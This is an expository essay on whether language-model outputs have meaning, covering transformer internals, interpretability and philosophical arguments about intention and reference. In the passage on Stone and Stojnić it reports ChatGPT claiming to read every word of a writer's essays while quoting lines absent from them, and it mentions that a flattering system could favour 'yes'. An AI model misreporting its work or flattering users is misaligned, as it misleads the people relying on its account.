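# Meaning, Interpretation and Interpretability in Language Models

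## What the three words mean, and how a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. The text a model produces is called its *output*, a word that leaves open whether the text means anything. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether it does. Some hold that an output is meaningful in much the way a person's sentence is, and others hold that it only seems meaningful to the people who read it. A research field called interpretability studies what goes on inside the models, and both sides of the dispute cite its findings. The arguments are hard to follow partly because "meaning" and "interpretation" each had several uses long before language models existed, and partly because "interpretability" sounds as if it must be about interpreting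 words, though it often isn't.

### From text to the next token

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary lists strings of characters, not their meanings, so it may have an entry for "bat" but no separate entries for the animal and the piece of sports equipment.

The model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output by repeated multiplication and addition, using a very large set of numbers called weights. It starts by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector is the same wherever the token occurs. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) gives the example of "bank", which older systems represented by a single vector whether the text was about rivers or money. The transformer,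 the design behind most current language models, starts with such vectors and revises them in stages, called *layers*, according to the surrounding text. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called an *activation*.

The network revises the vectors using a mechanism called attention. For each token, it computes a score against every other token it can draw on. To do this, it transforms the two tokens' vectors with two grids of learned numbers and takes the dot product of the results, which is larger the more closely they point the same way. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the new vector is a weighted sum: xᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight that token j has for token i and V is a third grid of learned numbers. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) illustrates this with "bat"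 in "John hit the ball with the bat". Comparing "bat" with the words before it gives the weights, and the weighted sum then narrows down which kind of bat is meant.

Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that link an ambiguous word to the clue that settles its sense, using pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In a tiny model with 14 million weights, one head gave the clue an average attention score of 0.76. Disabling such heads made the model worse at separating the senses, as measured against people's judgements of how related the two uses are. The tiny model's heads were easily disrupted when the clue moved or changed its part of speech, while a model with 410 million weights had several heads that were less sensitive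 to these changes.

In those sentences the clue has to come before the noun, because models of this type let a token draw only on the tokens to its left. Rivière and Trott therefore left out the part of their test set in which the clue came afterwards. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) states the general rule that the activation at a word depends on that word and the context before it. For example, a model computes the same activations at "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window" as in "A bat is no use without a ball", because the two sentences are identical up to that word. Later tokens can draw on "bat", so anything that "stuck in the window" does to settle the sense has to show up in the activations at those later tokens.

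What happens between the first layer and the last is less tidy than a steady sharpening. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models of 12, 28 and 64 layers. At every layer they measured the cosine distance between a word's activations in two contexts (0 if the vectors point the same way, 2 if they point in opposite ways). In the largest model the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones and fell back to 0.42 in the late ones. The predictions for the next token, however, went on drawing apart to the end. The team then took the activation for "bank" out of a sentence like "The steep bank holds the water", put it into "The local bank holds my money", and let the model carry on. In the early layers this did little. In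 the late layers about 95 per cent of the ten likeliest next tokens matched the sentence from which the activation came. So the late activations did still carry the difference between the senses, although the usual measure of distance half missed it. (The team tried "bat" too, but its sentences failed their checks on all three models.)

When no clue comes before an ambiguous word, several of its senses can be active at once. The evidence comes from an image generator, so it applies to language models only by analogy. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces the internal features behind the prompt "a bat" and reports activity for the animal, baseball and parties, though all five images showed a flying bat. When the researchers strengthened five baseball features, a baseball bat appeared beside the animal. When they strengthened them further, a baseball player replaced the animal in most of the images.

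After the last layer, a language model converts the activation of the final token into P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each item in the vocabulary given all the tokens before it. The program picks one of the likely candidates, appends it and runs the network again. It repeats this cycle for each token in "A bat is stuck in the window". The model assigns a single probability to the string "bat", which can refer to the animal or the cricket bat. Choosing the token therefore doesn't choose a sense, though the activations behind the choice may well differ between a chat about wildlife and a chat about cricket.

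The weights come from training, which has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over trillions of words of text and code and adjust the weights, step by step, so that it predicts the next token better. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers adjust the weights further, first on examples of good responses and then on people's rankings of the network's answers, until it behaves like a helpful conversational partner. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and can do nothing more sophisticated. This inference leaves out post-training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The training goal alone cannot settle whether models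 reason or mean anything.

### What the sentence means and what someone means by it

The sentence about the bat comes from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025). The two uses of "bat" are unrelated, so English in effect has two nouns that look and sound alike, and the sentence can express two *propositions*. A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. Propositions are also what people believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains. The bat sentence can express the proposition that a flying mammal is stuck in the window or the proposition that a piece of sports equipment is, and either could be true while the other was false.

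*Sentence meaning* is what a sentence means by the conventions of a language, whoever produces it. The conventions of English allow both propositions but don't determine which one is meant. *Speaker meaning* is what someone intends to convey by producing the sentence on an occasion. The standard account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) sets out his first version and its later repairs. On the first version, if Sita tells a friend that a bat is stuck in the window, she means that the animal is stuck there if she intends her friend to believe this, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. An intention with this structure is a *communicative intention*. The last condition rules out cases in which the evidence alone produces the belief. If Sita just pulled back the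 curtain and let her friend see the animal, her friend would come to believe it was stuck there, but Sita would not have meant anything.

Speaker meaning can also go beyond the words. "A bat is stuck in the window" is a warning when said to someone who is about to shut the window. Grice called what a hearer can work out in this way *conversational implicature*. One mark of it is that the speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself, for example by adding "but go ahead, it's behind the glass."

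What a hearer or reader takes from the words can differ from what the speaker meant. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita sees something in the window, thinks it is the animal and says it is a bat. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she did not say something true, and they infer that her intention helps to fix what she said, even against the only interpretation her hearers could reasonably adopt. The judgement is an intuition, and someone could accept it as a verdict on what Sita meant while denying that it decides what her words meant.

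If a language model prints the same seven words with nothing before them, the conventions of English still allow two propositions, and a reader will probably think of the animal. Researchers disagree about whether the output has any speaker meaning, because they disagree about whether a model has intentions at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that without intentions the output has no literal meaning either. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) avoids prejudging such questions by using "word" for a string of symbols that may or may not mean anything.

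Two easily confused kinds of theory bear on the dispute. A *semantic* theory assigns meanings to the expressions of a language. It lists both nouns "bat" and shows how either one combines with the rest of the sentence to yield a proposition. A *metasemantic* theory states the facts that give the expressions those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the first to describing a community's table manners and the second to explaining what about the community makes those its manners. Nobody in the debate over language models doubts what the bat sentence means in English. The disagreement is metasemantic, about whether the facts that give Sita's sentence its meaning also hold for a model's output, or whether other facts could give the output meaning instead.

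### Three uses of "interpretation"

In the everyday sense, to interpret an utterance is to understand it, using knowledge of the language and the situation to work out what the speaker wanted to get across. Sita's hearers did this and got her wrong, which was possible because she had something in mind.

Logicians use the word for an assignment of contents to expressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the sentence "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone adds that "he" is a certain Alfonso Arblaster and "them" the pigeons in his loft. The added information is an interpretation of the sentence. For the bat sentence, an interpretation would assign to "bat" either the class of flying mammals or the class of sporting bats, and would pick out a particular window. Nobody need have intended any of this. A logician can quite deliberately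 study interpretations that no speaker ever had in mind. (Logicians also say "model" for an interpretation that makes a sentence true, which has nothing to do with language models.)

When researchers interpret an AI *system*, they explain what it is doing, and their explanation need not mention the meaning of any sentence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) defines *interpretability* as the practice of giving such explanations in terms that people can understand. He notes in a footnote that "interpretation" might be a simpler name for the practice, but that "interpretability", which may at first have meant designing systems that are easy to interpret, has stuck.

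Chalmers uses audience to distinguish *explainability* from interpretability in a narrower sense. Explainability is for the people a system's decisions affect, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, while interpretability is for researchers and can be as technical as they like. *Behavioural* interpretability uses only a model's inputs and outputs, for instance by giving it many sentences about bats and recording how it continues them. *Mechanistic* interpretability examines the model's internals, as Scott and colleagues did when they moved activations from one sentence to another.

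Within mechanistic work, *algorithmic* interpretability aims to find the procedure a model carries out. One example is the search for heads that connect "lamb" with "marinated". *Representational* interpretability aims to find what the model's internal states stand for. For Chalmers, a representation must stand for something, such as Paris or cats, whereas much of the AI literature uses the word for any pattern of internal activity. Representational interpretability divides into *conceptual* interpretability, the search for concepts such as *bat* or *window*, and *propositional* interpretability, the search for propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire or intention directed at a proposition.

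The step from concepts to propositions matters because the same concepts can appear in different propositions. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing either that it should kill humans or that it should not. Similarly, *bat*, *stuck* and *window* could all be active in a model that represents the window as clear. Identifying the proposition still leaves open whether the system has it as a belief about the world, a goal, or a supposition for the sake of argument. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes.

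Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah introduced in 2020. The narrower technical use requires a claim about what causes what inside the network. The broader technical use, which is close to Chalmers's, includes any study of the internals. The other two uses are social and cover work by one particular research community or by the whole field. Measuring the distance between two activations for "bank" is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Swapping the activations and watching the predictions change is also mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, and it gives much better evidence that the model uses the difference between them.

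### Asking about meaning on its own

Belief and desire are normally states of a mind, and it is controversial whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers avoids this problem by using a looser notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat has a goal. One can also ask about meaning without first settling whether AI systems have minds. Grindrod (2023) lists five questions that popular discussion tends to conflate: whether ChatGPT is conscious, whether it is a general artificial intelligence, whether it can believe or intend anything, whether it understands what it writes, and whether it can use words meaningfully. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

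Grindrod assumes that the first four answers are no but still treats the fifth as open, because people use words meaningfully without fully grasping them. Grindrod cannot say what the essential feature of molybdenum is but can still talk about the same stuff that chemists talk about, plausibly because of facts about the linguistic community they share. If part of what gives a word its meaning lies outside the speaker's head, inspecting the speaker's head will not settle whether the word has meaning, and inspecting a model's activations would not settle whether the model's words do.

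The questions are distinct, but the answer to one can depend on the answer to another. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that literal meaning requires intentions, then a language model without intentions produces sentences that have no literal meaning. Grindrod disagrees, arguing that language, unlike thought, can draw on a system of words that already have meanings.

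## Does meaning require a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless. Their first premise is that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions. Their second is that language models have no such intentions. Anyone who thinks a chatbot's sentences mean what they appear to mean has to reject at least one premise. The first belongs to a tradition that began with Grice, but it goes beyond his account of speaker meaning.

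### How Grice defines speaker meaning

Grice (1957) begins *Meaning* by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin can mean measles, and it is contradictory to say that they do but that the patient doesn't have it. Grice calls this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice calls this nonnatural meaning. People who ask whether a language model's output means anything are asking about nonnatural meaning.

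He then introduces three conditions on a communicative intention, adding each new one after finding a case that meets the earlier ones but lacks nonnatural meaning. The first is that the speaker intends to produce a belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect B meets this condition, but he has not meant anything by the handkerchief. Grice therefore adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise this intention. Herod meets both conditions when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, since he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this. Even so, he is letting her know that John is dead, which is different from telling her.

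Grice compares a photograph with a drawing to show why the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention has to help produce the belief. A photograph of Mr X's wife being too familiar with another man will make Mr X suspicious whatever he thinks it is for, even if he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. The recognition also has to give the audience a reason for their response. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and the intention behind it. The grunt doesn't mean anything, because the man can't control his blushing.

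Later work changed the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Rachel asks for an acquaintance's name and Roger answers "Rose", knowing that the sound alone will jog her memory. He means that the name is Rose, but he isn't relying on Rachel to recognise his intention. In 1968 Grice revised the intended effect, so that the speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes something. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer constructed cases in which a speaker hides one of her intentions, and concluded that the relevant intentions must be common knowledge between speaker and hearer. On all these versions, a system means something by its words only if it has states about what its reader will think.

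Grice's account also does not require speakers to formulate their intentions explicitly, which he says is rare in ordinary talk. We generally take a speaker to intend what people normally convey with the words, and we use the context when there is doubt. For example, we assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. So even if a language model does no conscious planning, that would not by itself show that the model means nothing.

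The account of speaker meaning also does not directly imply that a sentence is meaningless when nobody means anything by it. In 1957 Grice suggested, as a first attempt, that an expression's standing meaning depends on what people in general intend by it. He later appealed to linguistic rules that speakers implicitly follow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to read him as reducing sentence meaning to speakers' intentions. On either view, the intentions or rules belong to a community. Grice says that a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, although it would be unnatural to say that somebody meant this by it. He adds that this meaning still seems to involve some reference to somebody's intentions, but they need not be the light's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is stricter because it requires whoever or whatever produces the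 words to have intentions.

### The cases for the first premise

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add two variations to the case in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal. In the first, Sita has overheard someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she repeats this without knowing which kind. What she reports depends on what the earlier speaker intended, because she is deferring to that speaker. In the second, she sees something stuck in the window and is sure that it is one kind of bat or the other, but cannot tell which. It would be very odd for her simply to say that a bat is stuck there. They infer that a speaker who isn't deferring must have one of the two kinds in mind.

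Pronouns raise the same problem without any ambiguous noun. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will take Maya to be the one in glasses. Readers who know that Sita can see distant things only through her red glasses will probably take it to be Sita. The passage can also mean that one woman is wearing the other's glasses. On all of these readings the pronouns refer back to earlier phrases, so the problem remains even if a model, which cannot point at anything, can use pronouns only in that way.

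"Malik is quite tall" has no definite truth value without a comparison class. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita babysits Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. The average for boys his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres, a figure they got from ChatGPT. Sita therefore says something true if she is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds, and something false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention generally selects the comparison class, and that nothing selects one when a model prints the sentence. They allow an exception for outputs that depend on an earlier prompt. This exception may cover many cases, because most chatbot outputs respond to a prompt, and the prompt can supply the comparison class, as when a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old.

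### From ambiguous words to all words

These cases concern words whose standing meaning leaves something open, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a sceptical reader could accept them and still think that a model uses other words meaningfully. To extend the premise to every word, they start from the fact that expressions are in themselves only sounds or marks, which would have different meanings in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give the marks their meanings in English, but conventions are arbitrary. "Awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings over time, and "football" means different things in Britain and Canada. People can communicate in a language only if speakers and hearers reliably settle on the same interpretation. Something must therefore connect a particular utterance with one set of conventions, and they hold that it is the speaker's intention.

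Their example is "There is something in the boot". In Canadian English the sentence is about footwear, and in British English it can be about the storage space at the back of a car. What Sita says depends on which variety she is speaking, and that depends on her intention. She can't intend just anything, however. Among Canadians in Toronto she cannot use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think that they will understand her. (When she mistakes the cricket bat for the animal, she does expect her hearers to understand her, since she doesn't know that what they see is a cricket bat.)

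The general argument is weaker than the cases that lead up to it. "Boot" has two established uses, so like the earlier cases it leaves something open. A word like "giraffe" has rival meanings only in languages that nobody speaks, and it isn't obvious that a speaker needs an intention to rule those out. The word's history might be enough, or the fact that the utterance occurs in an English conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that no such fact would be enough without an intention, and the existence of infinitely many possible languages doesn't show this.

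### Implicit intentions

Requiring speakers to form beliefs about conventions whenever they speak seems too demanding, because young children can talk without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and say that the attitudes their account requires can be implicit.

They define an explicit attitude as a thought that is made up of concepts, has a proposition as its content and can be put into words. An implicit attitude encodes information non-conceptually, has no propositional content, may be impossible to put into words, and shows itself in behaviour. Someone has an implicit belief about a system if she has internal units that correspond to the system's parts and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those parts. A speaker's implicit beliefs about her language consist in a correspondence between her concepts and the expressions she understands,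 which captures how each expression contributes to whether sentences are true or false. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so a speaker implicitly intends to communicate a proposition when her thought of that proposition explains what she says.

For instance, Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say that a bat is stuck in the window, she implicitly intends to communicate that the animal is stuck there. This requires much less than Grice's account does, since the definition of an implicit intention doesn't mention the hearer's recognition of anything. It also makes the second premise easier to challenge, because a model might have such an internal state without anything like a Gricean plan.

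Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models have no such states. One is that tokens, the units into which a model's text is divided, reflect frequency, and many are not words or meaningful parts of words. A common method builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together, so a vocabulary built from English text is likely to contain "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Another is that the string "bat" receives the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so a state involving that vector cannot determine which kind of bat an output is about. They also argue that nothing in the vectors identifies the input as language, since the same type of network can process amino acid sequences, browser histories or recordings of a fish's brain activity.

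Their further reason concerns training. Developers train a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intentions it has are to predict the next one. In their contrasting example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. A model computes probabilities and picks a token partly at random. Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, and a value of 0.7 or 0.8 tends to give the best text. Sita could also have chosen different words, but all her options would have expressed the same proposition, whereas a model's options may express different ones, and it can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

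These reasons are not equally strong. The model uses a single vector for both kinds of bat only at the start of processing, before its layers revise that vector. Whether the later activations separate the two kinds correctly is an empirical question. Tokenised input doesn't mark the meaningful units, but neither does the sound of speech. A listener has to work out whether someone said "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it". Inferring what a trained model does from how it was trained is an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

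The contrast with Sita depends partly on the level of description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe her answer in terms of beliefs and memories and the model's in terms of vectors and probabilities. In the blog reply *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea objects that a description of neurons would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. The absence of intentions from a low-level description therefore proves little, though this doesn't show that a model has any. The random sampling is harder to dismiss, because if the model could easily have printed the opposite answer, it is doubtful that a thought of the proposition explains the answer it did print.

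### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but hold that their sentences are still meaningful. So they reject the first premise, for people as well as machines. They claim only that a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary meaning, which leaves open whether the chatbot means anything by it. They doubt that chatbots have intentions mainly because post-training uses people's ratings of texts, and the texts rated highly needn't be those that convey one particular proposition. For example, a flattering system could favour the word "yes" whatever it conveys in the context. Forming an intention also involves a commitment, which makes a person stop considering options that conflict with it, and it isn't clear that choosing a highly rated text involves any such commitment.

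Stone and Stojnić argue in part that even critics of chatbots must treat chatbot outputs as meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines that did not appear in the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that calling these outputs false means treating them as expressing propositions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the outputs are false on the interpretation that a reader naturally supplies. Stone and Stojnić find such rewording cumbersome, but that does not show that it is incorrect.

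Their evidence about human speech is stronger. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, all healthy adult native speakers occasionally make slips of the tongue, such as "par cark" for "car park". Some slips replace one word with another. On the leading psychological models, a speaker begins with a concept to express, which activates an entry in her mental store of words. Activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry determines the sounds. This is usually the right entry, but sometimes it is a related one. Stone and Stojnić imagine a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She did not intend to use the word "rats", yet her sentence is false, and she would lose the point in a trivia contest. If the word's meaning had depended on her intention, the sentence would have been meaningless, or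 "rats" would have meant cats.

One could try to save the first premise by saying that the speaker must have briefly intended to say "rats". In *Just Words* (2021), Stojnić considers this defence for a speaker who says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racquet". Stojnić replies that "bat" wins the competition regardless of what the speaker intends, just as someone who reaches for a racquet can pick up a bat. *Words on Psycholinguistics* (2016) also used slips this way against the philosopher David Kaplan, who held that a speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered. Miller, in *Words Without Intentions*, also argues that intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for uttering a word.

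Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not discuss slips, but their definition allows two descriptions of one. They could say that the speaker's implicit intention is her thought about cats, since that thought explains why she spoke. In that case "rats" has its ordinary meaning although no intention matches it, and the first premise is false of that word. Or they could say that the selected entry for "rat" is the internal representation that drives her behaviour, so she did implicitly intend to use "rats". This saves the premise, but an implicit intention is then no longer something the speaker had in mind. A model would need only an internal state that is tied to one meaning and produces the word, and it is much less clear that models lack such a state.

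Stone and Stojnić also give a more cautious reply, which allows that a general intention may be needed to determine which language someone is speaking. A person who says "rats" instead of "cats" still intends to speak English. Slips then show that a speaker need not intend each word separately, but not that something with no intentions at all can utter words. Stone and Stojnić have to accept this limit, because every slip they cite or imagine comes from a person who was trying to say something.

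They therefore need to explain what makes a string of letters a word when nobody intends it. They propose that a system utters a particular word when it selects an internal item that goes back, through a chain of earlier uses, to the introduction of that word. This commits them to a claim about what happens inside a model. In her earlier paper Stojnić denied that parrots and recording devices utter words, partly because they lack a human store of words and a human language faculty. A language model lacks these too, but Stone and Stojnić answer that training gives it something that does the same job. Some occurrences of "racket" appear near words like "tennis" and "serve", and others near "din" and "banging". To predict both kinds of surroundings, the network has to treat the two sets of occurrences differently, and they think it ends up with distinct states that it uses when it produces the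 string. If a model had only one state for "racket", their account would not determine which of the two words it had produced.

This brings the two positions closer than their conclusions suggest. In the original case, Sita selected the entry for the animal, so Stone and Stojnić can agree that she said something false, and the case does not favour intention over selection. Speakers usually select the entry they intend, and when a slip separates the two, people ordinarily judge what was said by the entry selected. But relying on selection creates a difficulty for Stone and Stojnić, who stress that linguistic meaning is publicly recoverable even when a speaker's intentions depart from it. On their account, which "bat" Sita uttered depends on an event in her head that her hearers could not observe and would have guessed wrongly.

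### Rules for pronouns

Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language, rather than the speaker's intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first. If it describes a parallel event, "him" is Stanley, whose name has the same grammatical position in the first clause. To show that listeners follow rules and don't just guess at intentions, they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." If listeners were guessing at the speaker's intention, they would choose Thatcher, the only woman mentioned. But when the sentence is spoken with normal stress, they hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", and they still hear it even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

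The example is good evidence that a rule can override an obvious intention, but it doesn't show that rules settle every case. The rule for "him" determines who the pronoun refers to only once it is clear whether the second clause describes a result or a parallel event, and the words about Phil and Stanley allow both. The same goes for Sita and Maya. Sita is the one in red glasses if the second sentence explains how she managed to see so far, and Maya is if it describes what Sita saw. Stone and Stojnić treat such a text as ambiguous between two structures, each of which determines the pronoun's referent. They could say that a human speaker's production process settles the structure, as it settles the word. For a model, they would again need an internal state that does so. They also hold that similar rules govern other context-sensitive expressions, but they don't work through a case like "quite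 tall".

Another of their cases shows why judgements about particular examples are unlikely to decide the matter. A doctor wants Mary to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, which shows four but stopped an hour ago, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane, at seven. Stone and Stojnić say the nurse followed the doctor's instructions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree about the time, because the doctor intended "two hours" in its ordinary sense. "She" is harder for them, because they think its reference depends on the speaker's intention, and the doctor had Mary in mind. The natural verdict here depends on what the nurse could observe, but in the case of Sita and the cricket bat it depends on what the speaker had in mind.

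### If intentions settle only the ambiguous cases

If the step to all words fails, and a producer's intentions matter only where the conventions of the language leave something open, the conclusion about language models is much weaker. An output with no ambiguous or context-sensitive expressions would have its ordinary meaning, and it would be true or false. "A bat is stuck in the window" would still have no single interpretation if nothing in the model or the context selected one. But it would not be meaningless in the way a random string is, because the conventions of English would limit it to two propositions. Some outputs, such as "A bat is smaller than a house", would even be true on both interpretations.

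Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend their point about "tall" to quantifiers, words like "might" and "must", conditionals, predicates of taste and verbs like "believe". A page of text without any of these would be unusual, so many sentences would be partly indeterminate, including some in almost every long output. How much this mattered would vary. A reader who asks for a train connection is hardly worse off because "quite quick" has no exact comparison class, but if a pronoun in a doctor's instruction has no settled referent, the medicine could go to the wrong patient.

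It also matters whether a conversation can settle an ambiguity without intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal and has the ability to fly. They say that even here there is no fact about what "bat" means, and that readers choose the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and plainly false. Their verdict makes sense if context works as it does in Grice's example, where the fire is evidence of what the man calling for a pump intends. Such evidence can't settle what a word means if there is no intention behind it. The question about mammals can settle what "bat" means in the chatbot's answer only if the conversation itself helps determine meaning, as Stone and Stojnić hold for pronouns.

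## Can a model's words inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text?

A language model learns its words from text written by people who used them to talk about things in the world. Several philosophers think this history could give the model's words meaning even if the model intends nothing by them. They draw on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history.

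Most arguments on this question concern whether the model's words refer to things, not whether the model itself does. People can also refer to something different from what their words refer to. In an example from *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025), a neighbour admires "that deerhound" when the dog in front of her is a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, but her word refers to a different breed. Similarly, "Peano" in a model's output could refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano even if the model never refers to anybody.

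### Names, chains and experts

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description its users have in mind. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about or have false beliefs about. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a logic student whose only information about Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so when Luke texts a friend that Peano did, he says something false about Peano. If Luke's belief determined the reference, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

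*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) separates two parts of Kripke's own account. First, someone fixes what a name refers to, either in its bearer's presence, as parents do with a baby, or by stipulating that it stands for whatever fits a certain description. Then other people pick up the name and pass it on. Kripke imagines a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man doesn't know what a Feynman diagram is and would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann. He can still refer to Feynman because a chain of conversations leads from Feynman to him.

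Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for substances and species. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. Putnam also noticed that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she still says something false, because she defers to experts about what counts as a beech.

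Kripke and Putnam both required speakers to have certain intentions. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Putnam similarly required a speaker to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do. So externalism doesn't by itself show that a system without intentions can produce words that refer. Those who use it to argue that models' words refer also have to show either that models have the required intention or that something else can replace it.

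### From belonging to a community to repeating its words

Some critics say that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text have histories of use, which can determine reference even for a user who has no access to them. Luke is wrong about whom the history of "Peano" leads back to, but his word still refers to Peano. If a model learned from the same sentence and produced the same false claim, its "Peano" could refer to him too.

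This works only if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. As evidence that models can belong, Mandelkern and Linzen note that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways and can learn the inferences speakers make, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They regard this evidence as provisional. It is fairly weak, since a system that merely imitated members of the community would converse the same way. They also allow that a speaker may need an implicit intention to follow the community's use. They don't decide whether models have one, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who can refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

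Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so he can't appeal even to an implicit intention. He notes that on a weaker reading of Kripke's condition, a speaker need only lack the intention to use the name differently. Koch's own condition is slightly stronger, requiring some mechanism that keeps a speaker's use of a name in line with earlier use. In people this mechanism is usually an intention, but Koch argues that in a model it is the design, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text does.

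Green thinks this claim is false. Models build vectors from word statistics, and it is doubtful that people learn words like that. Some training text comes from people describing a beach ball they could see, or apologising, and a model can't see the ball. Despite these differences, Koch needs continuity only in what the words refer to. Luke doesn't use "Peano" as a historian of mathematics would, but his word still refers to the same man. Green considers whether "largely the same way" would be enough for Koch's argument but leaves the question open because he thinks he has a simpler argument.

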